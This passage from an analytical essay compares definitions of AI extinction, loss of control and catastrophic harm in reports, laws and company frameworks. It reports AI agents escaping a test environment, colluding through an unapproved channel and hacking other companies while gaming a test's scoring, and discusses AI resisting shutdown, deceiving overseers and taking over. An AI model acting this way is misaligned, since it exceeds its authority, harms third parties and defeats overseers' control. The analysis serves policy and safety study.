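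Hendrycks replied to such doubts by citing COVID-19, which the public hadn't expected either. The example is less helpful than it sounds, because epidemiologists had many earlier pandemics to study. A better answer is that researchers can test parts of the claim, such as whether an AI deceives its testers, resists being shut down or breaks out of a sealed computer system. Each result makes an extinction scenario more or less believable, although no single result could confirm all of it.

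Krueger told the parliamentarians that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A sceptic will object that if no test could reassure Krueger, his claim is not really open to evidence. Krueger would presumably answer that the builder must prove the system is safe, as a drug maker must with a new drug. But a drug can pass its trials, whereas he thinks no amount of investment will produce an adequate test for superintelligence in the foreseeable future. In practice his standard means nobody may build it, and he accepts this. He proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them if no cheaper way to stop the race would work.

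### Doom and p(doom)

Among themselves, AI researchers often say "doom" instead of "extinction", and call a person who expects it a "doomer". "P(doom)", which uses the mathematical notation for probability, began as a half-joking way to ask how likely someone thinks doom is.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some estimates of the risk. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

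These people weren't all answering the same question. Things could go really badly without anyone dying, and Hubinger's figure has a time limit that Hinton's lacks. Speakers also seldom say whether they are assuming that someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it and, if someone does, a 20% chance that it kills everyone. Her p(doom) is 20% if she assumes it will be built and 10% if she doesn't.

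"Doom" can include cases B and D for anyone who thinks they are bad enough. That makes it more flexible than "extinction" but much less useful in a forecast.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title turned the possibility of extinction into a conditional prediction. In the text, they narrow the condition and predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. A reader who sees only the cover could easily think the prediction applies to any superintelligence, however it is built.

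The condition also matters politically. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might still think the benefits are worth it, but nobody gains by winning the race if the winner dies too. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore wanted an international agreement to stop the race. In 2001, Yudkowsky had thought such worldwide restraint impossible and advised people to build a Friendly AI first.

A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released another short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. A signatory wrote in Asia Times that this was not another call for a temporary pause.

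The word "extinction" appears in the preamble, not in the statement itself. The preamble lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and risks to national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction". The Future of Life Institute used the same order in its announcement.

The organisers may have put extinction last because they had become less interested in it, or they may have been building up to the worst outcome. The order suited the people they hoped to attract, because someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may still worry about jobs and liberty. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the singer Kate Bush. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Altman, Hassabis and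 Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 sentence, did not sign this one.

The condition about public support goes beyond anything in the 2023 texts. The rulers in case D may have a superintelligence that they can control safely, so a requirement of safety and control wouldn't stop them, but they would also need the public's consent. The word "extinction" had left out cases B and C as well, but under this statement people could refuse both if someone asked them before building the superintelligence.

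### A letter from inside the laboratories

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident matched case E almost exactly, since an AI exceeded its authority and damaged companies before people stopped it.

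A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had signed it too. The letter first warns that a much better future "is not guaranteed", then turns to the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down, a weaker demand than a pause and much weaker than a ban. Neither the letter's opening nor its request mentions extinction.

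Some supporters still saw the letter as being about survival. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and wrote that the letter had raised his hope "that we will manage to not die". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By that summer, people could warn about advanced AI in public without focusing on extinction. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes a statement about the economic consequences of advanced AI, which over 200 economists, researchers and executives had issued two weeks before the letter.

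Talk of extinction returned in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger supported him in public, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That would be a strange thing to advertise to investors, but some people took the statements for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

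Axios reported that millions of people were discovering for the first time that AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction, more than three years after the heads of the three companies signed a one-sentence statement about that risk. The 2023 press release had cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, so the fear was not new to the public. But many apparently hadn't realised that the people building AI shared it. The statement had created common knowledge among experts, but much less among the public.

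Politicians responded too. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators that September on AI's "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, worded his warning more carefully than most. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that in that case "most people could die". He expected loss of control but described mass death only as a possibility, and he didn't claim that everyone would die.

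## Loss of control

Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about programs escaping their makers' control, and the pause letter of March 2023 asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Governments began using the phrase that autumn, and had put it into reports, codes and laws by the time Paul Christiano predicted in September 2026 that people would "permanently lose control" of a badly aligned superintelligence.

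A week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper that singled out three dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time: misuse, social harms and loss of control. The paper described two ways people could lose control. They might hand over increasingly important decisions until these became hard to take back, or AI systems might actively seek influence and reduce human control. The first is case C, the gradual handover, and the second could lead to case A or B. Each also makes the other easier, since an AI that already controls a lot needs less effort to gain the rest.

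The UK government argued that restoring human control becomes more expensive as production comes to depend on AI, and that many people might see this happening and still be unable to stop it, as with climate change. But the paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and a notice on the government's website explained that it did not represent government policy. The expert reviewers included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in May of that year that extinction from AI was not an urgent priority. Reviewing a paper isn't the same as endorsing it, but people who disagreed about extinction could evidently work on a text about loss of control.

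At the summit, Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, chaired a discussion called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". According to the UK government's summary (2023), current systems were still relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed when they had to plan over time. In its introduction to the new AI Safety Institute, the government wrote that some experts feared humanity "could lose control of advanced systems". None of these documents defined loss of control in a way that an engineer or a court could apply.

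### With or without a way back

Bengio chaired the scientific report that followed the summit. Its interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), noted that several hundred researchers had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction "without explicitly referring to loss of control". It also said that even an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. The report thus distinguished loss of control from extinction, which it treated as one possible consequence.

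The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defined loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems escape everyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it. Unlike most other documents, it also defined control, as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. It gave computer viruses as an example of something uncontrolled but bearable, since they have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

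That edition called the gradual handover "passive" loss of control. An AI's decisions may be too fast or too complicated for anyone to check, or people may trust the system so much that they stop checking. In "active" loss of control, the AI itself undermines human control, possibly because somebody told it to. Some AI researchers think humanity ought to give way to superior machines, and someone with that view and a capable enough AI could instruct it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. The word "loss" is slightly odd here because that person would have given up control deliberately, but everyone else would have lost it without agreeing to.

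More often, people worry that the AI will undermine control because it is misaligned. Even an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off. Mathematical models extend the argument to most goals a capable system could have. The 2025 edition was cautious about these models because some of them falsely assume that every goal consistent with an AI's training is equally likely to result from it.

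A year later the definition changed. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the systems still operate outside anyone's control, but now "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose an AI has copied itself onto computers all over the world, and engineers know that shutting down every data centre for a month would get rid of it. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely expensive, so the 2026 definition covers this case and the 2025 one arguably doesn't. Now suppose a runaway program baffles its operators for three days, until somebody finds a simple command that stops it. The 2025 definition might cover those three days, because nobody could see how to regain control, but the 2026 one wouldn't, because stopping the program turned out to be easy.

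The 2026 edition also moved passive loss of control into a footnote and covered part of it under human autonomy, alongside automation bias and chatbot companions. As a result, little of the report's material on case C still appears under "loss of control".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopted the newer definition because it seemed to limit the term to catastrophic and existential risks. That doesn't quite follow, since an AI that stayed indefinitely on a few thousand old computers, sending advertisements, might be impossible to remove but do less harm than ordinary spam. The study concedes in a footnote that the result won't always be catastrophic when recovery is impossible.

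### Eight more words, or seven more clauses

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which researchers from 13 countries contributed, kept the phrase about having no clear path to regaining control and explicitly included passively ceding it. So two international documents that Bengio helped to lead, published within a few months of each other, classified case C differently. The 2025 Singapore Consensus had referred to advanced systems "such as AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The 2026 version dropped those words, which had hinted that only a very advanced machine could escape control.

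The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, uses a much less demanding definition. Its first appendix defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ...". The loss does not have to last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the rest of the passage, which lists possible causes including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. Ten years earlier, misalignment had been the name for the whole problem.

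A review from the AI safety organization Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) collects several other definitions. In a statement from Shanghai that year, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, used nearly the same words as Bengio's report, but they dropped the clause about regaining control and added that the systems would be "posing catastrophic and existential risks". A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

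In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control incidents are. The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which qualifies, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The last is any other unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase applies only to the last item, a chatbot that answers in French after being told to use English meets the definition, but if it applies to all seven, hardly anything has ever met it.

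California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," including loss of control. Loss of control counts only if it involves a frontier model and causes death or bodily injury. The statute does not define the term, so developers have to interpret it themselves when deciding whether to report an incident.

| Definition | Must control be beyond recovery? | How capable must the AI be? | Must there be harm? | What do people lose? |
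|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | There must be no clear way back | General-purpose | No | Control, which includes oversight |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Recovery must be impossible or extremely costly | General-purpose | No | Control |
| EU Code of Practice | No | A general-purpose model | Not in the definition, though the Code treats it as a systemic risk | The ability to direct, change or stop the model |
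| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | There must be no clear way back | Advanced, "such as AGI" | No | Control |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | There must be no clear way back | Advanced | No | Control |
| Shanghai statement | Not stated | General-purpose | Catastrophic and existential risk, though not yet harm | Control |
| RAND | Not stated | Autonomous and general-purpose | Unintended consequences that could be catastrophic | Adequate oversight |
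| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Any level | Clearly only for the last of seven items | Obedience, in most of the items |
| California's SB 53 | No | A frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control, which the law doesn't define |

The distinction in the last column matters because oversight and control are separate, and a person can have one without the other. A night watchman who sees a burglar on a screen but can't leave his chair has oversight but no control. An engineer who has the means to stop a machine but is asleep has control in some sense but isn't overseeing it.

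Most of these definitions also depend on whether everyone has lost control of the AI or only a particular person has. If a criminal steals an AI and uses it skilfully, its developer has lost control of it and the criminal has gained it. The EU wording could be read to cover this, since the developer can no longer shut the model down. The international report's wording excludes it because someone still controls the AI. The same reason excludes case D, in which a small group rules the world through an AI that obeys them.

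Other texts vary even more in how intelligent the AI must be. Stix and colleagues found that some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans and others a superintelligence, while Stuart Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine". At the low end, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It studies only AI that seeks power, but acknowledges that a merely unpredictable AI would also qualify.

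### Twelve scenarios with a price

Stix and colleagues concluded that no existing definition was clear enough for officials to act on, so they examined the disasters that researchers had described. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, most of which never used the phrase "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Senate bill, the 2025 international report and the Singapore Consensus. They kept only the 12 scenarios whose cost they could estimate in dollars. Four of these end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

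They wanted to place each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, like stopping a row of dominoes halfway without necessarily standing the fallen ones up again. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, converted to a score by the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

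A loss of one dollar scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points, so a company's loss of $1 million scores 41. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

From the resulting graph they derived three degrees.

- Deviation. The AI causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control. The damage is great, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
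- Strict loss of control. The damage is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control.

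The three degrees are useful, but the graph supports them less well than it appears to. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes. A single estimate can't show that a pandemic that kills millions and ends within a year is severe without being very persistent, or that the AI that sends advertisements for ever from old computers is the reverse.

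They also observed that no scenario fell below the $1.4 billion line and inferred that the term doesn't cover small events. But they had chosen works about threats from future AI, which rarely describe in detail smaller failures, such as an agent losing a company's customer records. The lack of small events is partly a result of that choice, so it is weak evidence of how people use the phrase "loss of control".

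The strictest degree is even harder to define. The study's main chapter sets the boundary at "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and gives extinction as the chief example. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's own summary of the study, defines strict loss of control as human extinction. A footnote to the study excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain.

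Case B therefore fits neither category. If an AI has permanently seized power but keeps people in comfort, the loss isn't bounded, because nobody can reverse it, and it isn't strict in the summary's sense, because everyone is alive. Measuring the loss in money wouldn't capture it either, because economic output might well rise under the AI's management, and a total loss of control would then count as a gain.

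### July 2026

Officials had a real event to classify in July 2026, when a large number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

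METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they had been trying more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

The intrusion closely matched case E and made part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. The report had said in February that models' attempts to undermine oversight typically failed in basic ways or were detected. Someone did detect the July attack, but the victim announced it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

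Under the international report's definitions, this was not loss of control. OpenAI could regain control as soon as it knew it needed to, and doing so was neither impossible nor, on the scale those definitions imply, extremely costly. It was not loss of control under either Singapore definition either. The 2025 wording could be read to cover the period from 13 to 20 July, on the grounds that OpenAI had no clear path back while it did not know it needed one, but that reading would make every undetected fault a loss of control until it was detected.

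The EU wording fits much better. OpenAI could not "reliably direct" agents that left their test and broke into another company. Stix and colleagues had anticipated this reading and thought it too broad, because it would also include a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. They pointed out that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must significantly affect the European market and be able to spread widely. The shopping agent plainly doesn't qualify. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company on which many AI developers rely comes much closer, and whether it qualifies would probably depend on the effect on the market.

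RAND's definition depends on oversight, which was the most obvious failure. People can disagree about whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic", because "potentially" could include what the same agents might have done with a worse aim. The Shanghai statement raises the same question about the risks the agents posed. The Senate bill clearly covers the intrusion if its phrase about harm to humanity applies only to the last item.

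California's category would apply only if someone had died or been injured. The law separately covers a frontier model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was designed to provoke a model into escaping from it.

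Under Apollo's scheme, the intrusion was a deviation, which falls short of loss of control, unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. The word seems rather mild for 700 agents attacking a company together, which is far more serious than deleting a database. Stix and colleagues add that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse, and this one fits that description better than most.

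Both broad and narrow uses of the term have drawbacks. If officials call the July intrusion a loss of control, the public learns that control can be lost and recovered within about a week, with the companies still in business, and may be less alarmed next time. Stix and colleagues call this the danger of "crying wolf". But if the term is reserved for something irrecoverable, it applies to nothing that has happened, and a sceptic can fairly call it speculative. The definitions in force mix the two approaches, so a developer might have to plan for an event under the EU Code that it would never have to report in California.

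### Pilots, drivers and reactor operators

Stix and colleagues looked for guidance in other fields, where officials were using "loss of control" long before AI became a concern. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. On the road, it can mean that a car has left the path its driver intended. In the nuclear industry, it may refer to a runaway chain reaction, such as the one at Chernobyl, or to a missing radioactive source. Defence officials apply it to an enemy gaining control of a weapon and to the theft of information. In cybersecurity, it can cover unauthorized access to personal data, and in pharmaceuticals, an infection that spreads beyond control.

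They concluded that these meanings were too varied to settle what the term should mean for AI, and that no other industry had dealt with a machine that might itself drive the loss of control. A plane in a spin, for example, doesn't act to stop the pilot from recovering. This difference is important, but it applies only to active loss of control.

The comparison is more useful for explaining why officials find the phrase comfortable. A civil servant who has never read Bostrom knows that transport regulators investigate losses of control and that nuclear regulators write rules to prevent them. The phrase also allows for recovery, since pilots practise getting out of stalls and drivers can regain control after skidding on ice. A request for a budget to prevent and recover from losses of control is familiar to officials, whereas a request for one to prevent extinction would need a lot of explanation.

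In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included AI in his annual speech on threats to Britain. The House of Lords Library quotes his warning about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He added, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." He would have found that much harder to say if he had warned of an AI takeover.

"Loss of control" also leaves the cause open. "Takeover" implies that the machine is to blame and "AI-enabled coup" that the plotters are, but control can be lost through malice, a bug or a bad decision by a committee. Stix and colleagues made use of this openness. Since nobody agrees which abilities or tendencies in an AI would lead to disaster, they advised officials to focus on where an AI is used and what it is allowed to access and do. An agent should have only the tools and permissions its task requires, and some uses, such as running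 critical infrastructure, deserve extra caution. These precautions would help against both a misaligned AI and an aligned one with a fault, so a company can adopt them without publicly saying that its product might have goals of its own.

Several AI companies have adopted the phrase. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that xAI's 2025 safety policy treats loss of control as one of two major categories of AI risk, alongside malicious use. The South Korean company NAVER has a category with the same name, and Meta and Google DeepMind address related dangers in their policies.

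It is harder to show that anybody chose the words for these advantages. The UK paper needed a heading that covered both people handing over power and machines taking it, and "takeover" and "misalignment" would each have covered about half. Campaigners had also used the phrase in the pause letter, before governments did. Most of the works in Apollo's survey discussed these dangers without it, which suggests that it spread faster through official documents than through research.

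### Control by whom, and of what?

Chin and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Lee that people never had control of AI, and so can't lose it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since someone can switch off a laptop, but it is more convincing about AI as a whole. No person or institution decides how fast the technology develops or where it spreads, and most people affected by it have never had a say in either. It is therefore fair to ask who has control now when a government warns that "we" may lose it.

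Control also comes in different forms, and in 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four of them using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next service station. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from exercise. The passenger has less control at each stage, but few passengers would choose the motorway over the service station. Because people want to give up some control to a capable machine, a definition of "loss of control" has to separate the loss they want from the loss they don't.

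Chin and colleagues thought that the literature should have established what control is before discussing its loss. They proposed that being in control means being able to set goals that one could plausibly reach and reliably reach them, not primarily having power over something else. In their example, a farmer who has a magnificent harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

They give four requirements for control. Someone must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The person or institution must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system must not work against one another. They count failure in any of these as a loss of control. In July OpenAI apparently failed at sensing, since it took a week to learn that the attackers were its own agents, but it could still intervene.

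On this account, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If faulty AI systems threw food deliveries into chaos, people would have lost control of their food supply, although no AI controlled it or was trying to. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is relative to who has it and at what level. OpenAI lost control of a test and Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems, but humanity as a whole lost very little control.

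This is clearer than anything in the official definitions, but it is also broader. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time, at levels well below superintelligence. A warning that also applies to any badly run supply chain won't persuade anyone to treat AI as a special case. To treat it as one, a government needs the narrower international definition, which requires that recovery be impossible or extremely costly.

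Even then, keeping control is not always good. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that people admire self-control but condemn control over other people, of which slavery is the extreme form, so some kinds of control over AI might be wrong too. The wrong people may also have control. The rulers in case D oversee their AI closely and can adjust it or switch it off whenever they like, so they have control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it.

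## Severe harm and catastrophic risk as thresholds

Companies and governments that want to prevent an AI disaster have to decide how much damage counts as one. "Extinction" and "takeover" refer to particular outcomes. From 2023, companies and then legislators instead set a level of damage and called anything above it "severe", "critical" or "catastrophic".

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. Each framework would explain when severe risks, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, according to the UK government, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The publication history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)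 shows that more organizations had joined by February 2025.

"Intolerable" is an old word in industrial safety, where it usually comes with a probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. The Seoul promises contained no such figure. Tech Monitor reported that the signatories hadn't agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, though they would consult governments and other outsiders. Each company could therefore choose where it would have to stop, which probably made it easier for 16 of them to agree. At the end of the summit, the UK government announced that 27 countries would work on shared thresholds.

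### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, defines catastrophic risk in a footnote as any risk that could cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, or kill or seriously harm "many individuals". The footnote adds that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), is about "severe harm", defined, again in a footnote, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The dollar amount is the same as in the first version, but "many individuals" has become "thousands of people", and the definition no longer mentions existential risk.

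The new definition still includes extinction, because an event that kills everyone also kills thousands. The 2025 version also made AI self-improvement one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks most closely, partly because of "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself". But it removed an explicit statement that the company had existential risk in mind. That statement had been easy to miss, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article, said that the 2023 version's risk categories stopped short of considering existential risk.

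"Catastrophic" was a loose word inside OpenAI too. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the company's head of preparedness described his subject as "anything that is merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you".

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of "catastrophic" risk. OpenAI used almost the same figures for "severe harm" in 2025. Anthropic still uses "catastrophic risks" when describing the framework it publishes to comply with California law. Google DeepMind prefers "severe harm", but the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gives no number of deaths or dollars for the term. The adjective therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much damage a company has in mind.

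### How a level of damage becomes a rule

OpenAI can't count the deaths a model might cause before releasing it, so it tests the model's abilities instead. It describes how an AI's abilities could lead to severe harm, decides what level of ability would significantly raise the risk, and checks whether the model has reached that level.

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. At the "Critical" level, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself if connected to the right equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The biological tests cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. OpenAI treats any one set of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities,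 because somebody may later find a better way to draw them out.

OpenAI tracks an area most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria. Meta used "catastrophic" where OpenAI uses "severe".

In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because the risks didn't fit these criteria or its definition of severe harm. In 2023 the highest risk level for persuasion had been a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The company kept its rules against political manipulation and argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Still, the definition might not cover an AI that persuaded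 a country to give up its government without killing anyone or destroying any property.

The definition also leaves out how unlikely severe harm has to be. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A 1% annual chance of killing 5,000 people and a one-in-a-million annual chance of doing so are both risks of severe harm, but the first amounts to an average of 50 deaths a year and the second to one death every 200 years.

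The framework affected OpenAI's work in 2026. In August, the company had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The July break-in at Hugging Face also contributed to these decisions.

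OpenAI announced that it would change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still judged the release by whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI has since introduced "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

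### Figures in the law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses "catastrophic risk". The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the vetoed bill a stricter version of the new law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described New York's RAISE Act as still under consideration. The New York legislature had passed that bill with a "critical harm" threshold of 100 people, but amendments in 2026 largely adopted California's definition.

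The last column of this table applies each threshold to an invented event in which an AI carries out a cyberattack on a power grid without human supervision. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage comes to $700 million.

| Text | Term | People | Damage | Does the event reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", without a number | At least $500 million for some kinds of event | Yes, on damage |
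| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, on deaths |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Critical harm | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, on deaths |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Depends on its wider effects |
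| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |

SB 1047 covers the attack because of the $700 million in damage, and SB 53 covers it because of the 60 deaths. If 45 people had died instead, only SB 1047 would cover it. The attack isn't close to severe by OpenAI's definition, since $700 million is less than half a percent of $200 billion.

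SB 53 defines a *risk*, so a developer has to assess beforehand whether its model could foreseeably contribute to an event of this size. Afterwards, the numbers help determine whether the developer must report what happened.

Short summaries of SB 53 can misstate its threshold for human harm. Fortune (2026) gives it as more than 50 deaths, but the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* correctly includes people who are seriously injured. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 others would therefore meet the statute's threshold but not Fortune's version.

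The AI must also have caused the harm in a single incident, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

If an AI running a railway misreads a signal and 60 passengers die in a collision, the death toll is above 50, but none of those descriptions fits. A person who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on the list. California's "catastrophic risk" may exclude the kind of accident that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses, even when it kills more people than the cyberattack.

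The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, but the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

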